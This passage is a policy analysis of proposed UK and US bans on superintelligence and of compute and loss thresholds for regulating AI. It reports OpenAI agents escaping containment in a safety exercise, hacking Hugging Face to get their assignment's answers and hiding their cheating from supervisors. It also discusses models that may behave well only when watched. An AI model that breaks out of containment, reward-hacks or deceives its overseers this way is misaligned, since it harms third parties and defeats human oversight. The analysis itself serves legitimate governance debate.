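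To stay within the law, the company should have filtered the data, checked that its rewards did not favour intrusion, and studied in advance how coding skill carries over into hacking. It should have tested the model during training as well as at the end, and stopped to reconsider when the scores jumped. If it used AI agents to run the training, a person should have approved their methods before each stage. The company should also have kept records of all this. These steps would give it a good defence to a charge of recklessness, but would not guarantee an acquittal.

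The Home Secretary would also have to create a scheme to protect people who report accidental results, if they took the prescribed measures. The law would take effect three months after royal assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme, so the offences could apply for up to three months before the protection did.

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to stop or restrict the use of a model if its hacking skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the company had broken no law. A direction lasts for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons.

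The example also shows that the draft does not define what a new model has to improve on. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, a small firm could face prosecution for catching up with products that anyone can already buy. If it is with the best model available, only the leading company could be prosecuted. The section that sets the fine for ignoring precautions also cites the wrong subsection. It refers to 13(7), which deals with reviews, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence.

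### The lawyer's objection

In 2025 the lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticised proposals that define banned AI by the harm it could do, such as a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction. Hernandez argued that nobody can apply such a definition until the harm has happened, and that companies will find ways around it. Hernandez considers nuclear agreements, which specify quantities of material, a better model.

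The first part of this objection is strong against section 3 by itself. Section 3 covers what a system "can" do, so on paper it applies before any harm. But it is hard to see what evidence would persuade a jury that an AI system could neutralise the intelligence services when it had never tried. Only the catastrophe itself would prove this conclusively. Testers can measure parts of the ability, such as breaking into a simulated network, but experts would then disagree about whether the parts added up to the whole.

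The precursor rules largely answer this part of the objection. Prosecutors could charge a developer with improving a precursor skill or pursuing automated AI research without having to prove that a superintelligence existed or was close. Officials could also intervene on the basis of test results while a model was still in training.

But the outcome definition then has little practical effect. It explains why the law exists and creates the offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence, which prosecutors could rarely prove in time. Most cases would be about the precursor skills and accelerants. In practice, the draft bans a list of abilities and one kind of research, and it has to be judged on that basis.

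The precursor rules deal less well with avoidance. Companies could try several things:

- They could release many small upgrades, and argue that none of them was a meaningful increase.
- They could avoid finding out. The draft imposes no general duty to test for precursor skills, although the regulations could prescribe test methods, and inspectors could run tests of their own without letting the company watch.
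- They could pay someone to approve an AI system's research plans without reading them. For precursor skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the rule on automated research has no equivalent wording.
- They could do the work abroad. The offences apply only if a substantial part of it takes place in the UK.

A precise threshold would be easier to enforce, and Hernandez's preference for one is understandable. The draft lets the Home Secretary set thresholds, but they would only be evidence of a material improvement, and a court could disagree. A company therefore could not avoid liability just by staying slightly below a published number. But honest companies could not be sure where the line is either, which is a lot of uncertainty for an offence that could carry a life sentence.

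### Does the bill leave useful AI alone?

ControlAI says a ban on superintelligence would not affect specialised AI. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for a "surgical" bill and for binding rules on "the most powerful AI systems".

This is true of many products. Software that reads X-rays, predicts protein shapes or translates documents has none of the four skills. The word "independently" also protects tools that a person directs step by step, so a security expert could use a program to suggest possible weaknesses in a network and then decide what to try.

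But the bill does not separate specialised AI from general AI, so it could cover some specialised systems. The clearest case is AI that tests a client's network by breaking into it. The client consents, but a criminal could use the same ability without consent, so a British company that set out to improve that ability could be committing the main offence. An AI agent that could run an online shop and reinvest the profits might have the skill of acquiring financial resources. One that could design delivery vehicles without supervision might have the skill of developing high-risk technology, if officials decided that the vehicles posed a substantial risk to public safety.

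The draft has some protection against overreach. Before setting precautions, the Home Secretary must give Parliament evidence that they restrict no more than the threat requires, and must review that assessment at least every six months. The burden on a developer must also be proportionate to the risk. These limits apply only to the precautions, not to the intentional offence, for which the benefits of the work are no defence.

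The protection for tools will also matter less as AI becomes more autonomous. Narayan's statement described frontier models that, once given a long task, complete it with little human involvement. Much of what companies now want to sell is therefore independent in the draft's sense.

ControlAI could fix part of this by exempting authorised security testing, or by covering an improvement only if it brings a system measurably closer to threatening the state. Either change would permit more useful AI, but it would also give developers a new argument for continuing, and supporters who think one mistake could be fatal may not accept that.

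### The government's narrower alternative

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were open to narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Stan reported that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and an international agreement. The government did not change its position. The bill's second reading was set for 13 November, but private members' bills very rarely become law without government support.

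Sobel acknowledged in Politics Home that the bill may not deliver an international agreement by itself, but wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with" the threat.

The UK government's policy is to regulate most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators and to take targeted action where necessary, according to a ministerial answer of 28 September (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach resembles Governor Newsom's reason for vetoing California's release ban, and it is no better suited to a system that escapes its operators. Ministers have not ruled out going further, and Narayan (2026) promised in a letter to a Commons committee to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was struggling to agree on how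 far its rules should go.

That month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let officials inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model.

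Powers of this kind let officials examine a particular model and act on what they find, without having to define superintelligence or prove what a system might one day do to the army. The clause would also apply to developers anywhere in the world, whereas Sobel's bill covers only work done in the UK, which Smith points out has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. But a model that a company kept for its own research might never become part of a critical supply chain, and the clause as Smith describes it would not prohibit anyone from building a superintelligence.

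Smith mainly objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament had little time to examine it. Smith also fears that developers will keep their best models out of Britain, and cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures predate the clause, so they don't measure the effect it would have. But the risk is real for a country that needs foreign AI to defend its networks. In the same week, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites.

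## Can a law ban a list of dangerous abilities?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), a US bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would outlaw any AI system that shows even one of six listed traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The list avoids the main weakness of the British draft's definition, because testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer network without proving that it could defeat an army. But the leading models of late 2026 already have several of the listed traits, and any AGI would have some of them, however safe it was.

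### Does the definition of superintelligence include AGI?

The bill permanently bans developing or deploying superintelligence. In a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AGI matches human performance by definition, so this wording would ban it. A developer could not avoid the ban by showing that its AGI was safe, because the definition depends only on how well the system performs.

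The bill that reached Congress three weeks later sets a higher threshold. It covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press story, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses the word "exceeds". An AGI that only matched human performance would fall outside this definition.

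How capable a system must be to meet the definition depends on which people a court compares it with. A leading model of late 2026 is better than an average adult at mathematics, programming, translation and legal research, and a prosecutor could argue that it already outperforms such a person in most domains. It would outperform the best expert in far fewer. Ganglani (2026), a software engineer, argued in the October commentary *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no model on the market met the definition, since even the best ones failed tasks that a competent intern could do. But a system can fail some tasks and still outperform people at most of them.

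The bill's other definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system needs to meet only one of the two definitions, so Ganglani points out that a narrow model with no general intelligence might qualify if it could design a sufficiently deadly pathogen. Prosecutors would have the same trouble proving that a system has this ability as they would under the British draft.

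### The six traits

The bill does not rely on either definition alone. It also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Reason reported. Five of the six characteristics it lists are the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers;
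- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Reason described the first two abilities, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the other three. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), gives it as an example of what the bill would ban.

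The bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of the six abilities. It counts internal use as deployment, so it covers models that a developer keeps for its own research, which the EU's rules may miss. It also covers small models, such as a cheap one trained only to break into power stations. Governor Newsom complained that California's SB 1047 left small models out.

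The words "could lead to" may be too broad. If a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, many ordinary improvements might count as precursors. For example, giving a model a lasting memory, which GPT-5 lacked, could plausibly lead to superintelligence, but it would also help a doctor who wanted the model to remember a patient's history.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

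Alongside its permanent bans, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems (those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to Stan). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could prolong the pause by not appointing anyone to run the department, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund it.

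After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reported that companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist, with advice from a board of AI experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

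A person who broke or tried to get round the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as a court ordering its dissolution.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An AI company that had published test results showing its model could hack into computers would struggle to claim it did not know the risk. The companies that test most carefully would therefore create the best evidence against themselves, unless the bill protected them.

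### Which traits do current models have?

Hacking is the clearest case. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). OpenAI had already said in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's own safety framework.

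OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the products customers use do not "display" the trait. That may be a reasonable reading of the word. But models have also hacked when no one had switched off their safeguards for this kind of test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

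The same incident is good evidence of deception. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders' office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

The best evidence on automated research is an estimate published on 5 November by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Reason's summary, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. AI had therefore raised the pace of improvement by at least 50% of its earlier level.

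People could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research. But Del Schlangen points out in Reason that the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, with no adverb limiting that word. The sponsors more or less conceded that today's models can do this when they wrote in a September press release that the models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A company could still argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, from choosing the question to interpreting the results, and that its model does only some of the steps.

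A model's ability to help with weapons is harder to judge from public evidence. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 had failed to rule out this ability, but they had not confirmed it. According to Roll Call, the bill covers the capacity to "uplift" weapons design. If any help counts, a model that explains university chemistry well may have that capacity. If the help must go well beyond what a library offers, officials would need to test each model with people who know how to make such weapons.

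Whether models can modify their own functions depends almost entirely on how the phrase is defined. The weights of a typical model do not change while people use it, but an AI agent can rewrite its own instructions, save notes that alter what it does next time, and build new tools. If changes like these count, most agents sold in 2026 have this ability, and so does a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk.

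The Hugging Face incident does not show that models have the last trait, because agents that escape containment might still stop when ordered to. Even without it, leading models have at least two of the six traits (hacking and deception) and very probably a third, and the bill requires only one.

### Why the list bans safe AGI

The list treats a system that can do something dangerous the same as one that tends to do it. This matters most for deception. A program that plays poker well has to bluff, so it can deceive humans, but nobody thinks poker software will cause a catastrophe. Similarly, any language model that can write a convincing liar in a short story can also write a lie, whether or not it tends to deceive people.

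Human-level AI would have the same problem. People can do AI research, break into computers and deceive one another, so a system that matched skilled people across most cognitive tasks could do these things too, even if it never harmed anyone and always obeyed its operators. So the introduced bill's list of traits would still ban AGI, even though the bill no longer defines superintelligence as AI that can "match" humans. The bill has no exception for an AGI shown to be safe.

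By contrast, a ban on systems that resist shutdown would still permit an AGI that always let people switch it off, which is at least conceivable. Legislators who want to permit safe AGI need more traits like resistance to shutdown, which describe what a system does when it has the opportunity. Such traits are harder to test for than abilities, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs that it is being watched.

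### The critics and the sponsors' reply

In Reason, Schlangen objects mainly that the bill would punish companies for what AI might do in future, although the bill's title suggests that it concerns only superintelligence. Ganglani similarly argues that the bill bans "a destination" and then criminalizes the steps towards it. He thinks working engineers should worry more about the precursor traits than about the prison sentences, because the traits are much vaguer than superintelligence.

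Some people who share the sponsors' fears also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between President Trump and President Xi. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

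The sponsors intend the bill to stop current work. When Sanders announced it, he said it would "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". He argued that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced when their leaders admit they do not fully understand it. Some of the companies' employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed the bill and told the Associated Press that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

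The announcement also lists the companies' promises. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their systems became unsafe to operate and they lacked the necessary safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say their bill would hold the companies to these commitments.

This is a good answer to anyone who says Congress has no business stopping frontier research. If companies think certain abilities should make them stop, a law can reasonably require it. But this does not fully answer Schlangen, because the bill does much more than pause new work. A pause would let people keep using existing models. The ban on traits also covers possessing and deploying a system, and it does not expire when the new department opens. A hospital that used a leading model to write software could be deploying an illegal system.

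The ban on traits also doesn't fit well with what Casar has said about it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". In a television interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described the target as AI so powerful that it goes beyond human ability "to control it or turn it off". Of the six traits, only resisting shutdown comes close to that description.

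The ban on traits also conflicts with the new department's job of chartering companies that build advanced AI, because almost every advanced system would have a listed trait and would therefore be illegal. The department could try to get a company to remove the trait before granting it a charter. Training a model to refuse requests to hack is fairly easy, but the ability may remain, and someone may find a way to make the model use it. Removing the ability itself could make the model worse at programming, since finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

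Lawmakers could write a better list by borrowing from the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework rates how severe a model's hacking ability is and reserves its strictest measures for the highest level. A statute could do the same by banning, for example, any model that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. The AI Security Institute's hardest test would separate GPT-6 Astra, which passed, from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did. Such a law would still ban some of the best models available, but companies would know why, and poker software would not be affected.

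Congress could also use the list to decide which systems officials should examine. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary already treats self-modification as something that should put officials on alert. A trait that is too vague to define a criminal offence does little harm as a warning sign, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary inspection rather than a prison sentence.

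### The narrower plan to ban recursive self-improvement

The day after METR published its estimate, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes. The larger bill has little chance of winning them. When it was introduced, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

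The fear behind the proposal is that improvement could speed up until nobody could keep track of it. If a company takes 12 months to develop a new model, and each model can do research twice as fast as the one before, the next model would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The total would never exceed two years, so in theory the company could make an unlimited number of improvements in that time.

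Real research would not follow this arithmetic for long. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need chips, electricity and time. If each model speeds up research only a little, or if new chips arrive slowly, progress could be fast without continuing to accelerate. METR's figure shows that AI has already accelerated one company's progress, but not whether the next model will accelerate it further. That further acceleration would make the process recursive in the dangerous sense.

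A skinny bill would deal with this danger better than a general list of traits. It would leave out deception, chemistry and most other abilities that ordinary products share. It would also apply to relatively few organisations, because few can afford to train frontier models. Casar wants it to last "until we have better control on the situation", so the ban would be conditional, unlike the permanent one in the larger bill.

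But Casar has not explained how it would work. When asked, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The closest the Act comes to a definition is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Copying that into a skinny bill would bring back the problem of banning models for what they can do. A bank would lose a model that helps its programmers because the same model could help Anthropic's researchers.

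The British draft avoids this mistake by banning work towards automated AI research, rather than every model that could take part in it. The bank could keep its model, and Anthropic could too, as long as it did not let the model run the research.

### Where does coding help end?

Legislators would then have to say how much of the research an AI system may do. Ganglani argues that self-improvement is not a "binary switch", and the work that AI already does for AI companies bears this out. In rough order of independence, a system might:

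- complete a line of code that a researcher has started;
- search for the best training settings, such as how much to adjust the weights after each mistake, by trying hundreds of combinations;
- write a test for a new model, run it, and rewrite its own code until the results improve;
- propose experiments, run them and decide which results to pursue, while a person reads a weekly summary;
- design and train its own successor without asking anyone.

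Almost nobody would want to ban the first, and supporters of a skinny bill would certainly ban the last. The second shows why "automate" is a poor test. Engineers have used automated searches of this kind for many years. Ganglani calls them a weak form of self-improvement, but the software has no understanding of AI and can only try settings that a person has specified.

A law could require a person to approve each experiment, and companies could keep records of the approvals for inspectors to read. But if AI agents proposed 2,000 experiments a week to a researcher who works 40 hours, the researcher would have only 72 seconds for each one. The company would be obeying the law while the AI system effectively made the decisions. Legislators could limit how many experiments one person may approve, although a company could then hire more people.

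A law could instead limit AI's effect, for example by forbidding a company to let AI more than double its rate of progress. This is closer to what people fear, and METR's work suggests that outsiders can estimate it. But they can do so only after the progress has happened, and they must separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips, more staff or a lucky idea. Two competent evaluators could reach different answers, so their estimates would be a weak basis for imprisoning an executive.

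The last stage, in which an AI system starts a large training run for its successor, is probably the easiest to regulate. Such runs are expensive, use many chips and leave records, so a rule requiring named people to design and authorise them would be reasonably clear. The rule would not affect anyone who used AI to write a website. However, METR found that most of the recent acceleration came from AI use at a company where people are still in charge, so a ban on fully autonomous training could leave most of it legal.

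A broader ban would also stop some safety research. An AI system that can run experiments to make models more capable can also run experiments to test whether models lie, and both are AI research. Legislators could exempt safety work, but companies would have a strong reason to label their projects as safety work, and the same discovery can improve both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to control and more useful as a research assistant.

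The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends managing automated research instead of banning it, by reducing the risks while speeding up defensive and commercial uses. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and let the center advise senior officials directly. It also wants intelligence agencies to collect more information about AI development abroad. These measures would help officials notice if research was starting to get out of control, though they would not by themselves give officials the power to stop it. Any ban would also require officials to notice this.

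## Can computing power mark the line?

Under a limit on training compute, officials would only have to count the operations used to train a model, not judge what it can do or how much of a company's research its AI systems carried out. The European Union and California already use such counts to decide which developers have extra safety duties, and some proposals would use them to decide which models nobody may build.

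Developers can estimate the count before training starts, when they can't yet test the model's abilities. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act relies on such estimates, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the limit.

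Large training runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a company might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 32,000 chips three months. The chips would fill a large data centre and draw tens of megawatts, so investigators could estimate the size of a run from purchase records and electricity bills.

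The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California's is 10<sup>26</sup>, so the model in the example falls between them. Developers may legally cross either threshold, but doing so brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. Complying takes the developer of a harmless model only some time and money. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. Under those rules, the developer of a harmless model over the limit would have to abandon it.

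### How quickly does a limit go out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, through better data, model designs and training methods. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models every year.

The best-known recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each model a capability score, *C*, based on its results in many tests. They then assumed that

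*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same methods throughout each family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, every year.

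At that rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need fewer operations than the EU's limit after about 15 months. After two years, it would need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6 ÷ 6, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and producing it in three months would take 900 H100s instead of 32,000.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on the Llama family used and the margin of error. The Llama 3.1 models gave a much higher rate than the older families, and the researchers could not explain why. When they tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

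A smaller experiment suggests a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year.

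| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (roughly Patel and Han) | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4× (Ho and colleagues, Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
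| 20× (Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

*Compute needed for a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.*

The two studies may disagree partly because of scale. Many improvements help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If such improvements are common, small projects will catch up more slowly than the sixfold figure implies, and a low limit will last longer than a high one. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improved at the same rate at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

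Their figures also give a rough idea of what freezing training compute would achieve. Scores at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised them by about 0.3. So if a law stopped anyone from using more compute than today, progress might continue at about half the pace. The law could slow progress more than that, since companies also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

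### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how many models exceed the legal limits. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Anthropic's count, most of its new models used too little compute to count as frontier models under California's law.

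Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that relying on this limit had left the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

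The strongest models may still be large despite the disclosure. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, which could include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. California's limit may therefore still cover the best models, while missing others that were the best in the world a few months earlier.

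OpenAI has released a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token, and it grows as the model gives that token less probability. The published figure is an average over many tokens.

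METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it finds better methods, so this is not a measure of efficiency. The sudden change may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Even if that is right, such a sudden change is awkward for legislators, because a limit that looks sensible in January could be badly out of date by June, and an annual review would come too late.

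### What a count of operations misses

Developers can greatly improve a model after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

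California's law counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, and McCandlish's figures for Claude include them too. But a single total gives every operation equal weight, although an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more to a model's abilities than one spent on pretraining. Two models with equal totals can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Distillation, which means training a cheap model on a strong model's answers, causes a bigger discrepancy. The cheap model benefits from computation that another company paid for. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason, so someone with access to a strong model can exceed the sixfold rate. A law could add the strong model's compute to the cheap model's total. But the web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer who only collected web pages might have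 to count part of the compute used to train every leading model.

A measure of training compute also excludes the computing power used to run the model. A reasoning model produces a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and more steps often lead to a better answer. Users can also let it try a problem 50 times and keep the best attempt. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of longer reasoning from those of reinforcement learning, because companies adopted both within a few months.

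Finally, running many agents together adds nothing to the training total, even if they can do things that one agent can't. More than a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. Counting the compute used to run them would barely raise the total. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so if a thousand agents each produced ten million tokens with a model of 100 billion weights, they would use 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 0.002% of California's limit.

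Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models is therefore stronger than it was in 2024. Compute limits also cover large but harmless models. A ban based only on compute would forbid a weather model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even though the model could not write software or deceive anyone.

### Lowering the limit every year

The simplest fix is to lower the limit as methods improve. The European Commission can already change its limit by delegated act, without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

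If the sixfold estimate is right, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to fall to 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years to cover the same capabilities, which is less than the estimated total for DeepSeek-R1. A year later the limit would have to be 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A developer could reach that with 150 H100s in three months. At $2 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $650,000, which many universities could afford.

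Regulators could probably manage this if crossing the limit only meant filing a report. Lowering the limit for a ban is much harder, because the ban would cover more organisations each year and forbid more work that has nothing to do with dangerous AI. Regulators would also be guessing how fast to lower it. If they divided the limit by six every year and the true figure was two, the limit would be 27 times lower than necessary after three years. If the true figure was 20, it would be 37 times too high.

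Even a perfectly chosen schedule would not cover models that gained their abilities from distillation or longer reasoning. The schedule would also eventually reach a level at which nobody could detect violations, because a few hundred chips look much like an ordinary company's servers. backslashN worries that this makes agreements based on monitoring large clusters much less secure. One reply was that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

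### Counting all of a company's compute

Regulators could instead look at everything a company does with its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job, classify it by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% to serve customers, 4% for other research and 4% to check for misuse, with most of the rest idle. Companies would then move compute out of capabilities research.

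This method would cover the small experiments, reinforcement learning and training data generation that a limit on single runs can miss. It would also stop a company from splitting one large run into several smaller ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, so the idea has some support in the industry.

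The rule's weak point is that it depends on classifying research. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that a precise definition is hard to give. A company trying to evade the rule would describe its experiments as safety research, as it might under a ban on automated AI research. Auditors would need enough expertise and access to confidential work to tell the difference.

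A cap on the share of compute that companies can use to improve their models would also favour the largest companies. With a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 of them for this, while a rival with 50,000 chips could use only 7,500. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think this delay would probably be too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use the year to agree on something stronger. The cap also would not identify which models are unsafe.

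### Limiting loss instead of compute

Another option is for developers to compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and OpenAI published its loss figures to support the idea. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

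Loss has an advantage over compute because it accounts for improvements in training methods. If a company finds a way to train a model with a sixth of the operations, the compute total falls but the loss stays the same. Developers can also watch the loss during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

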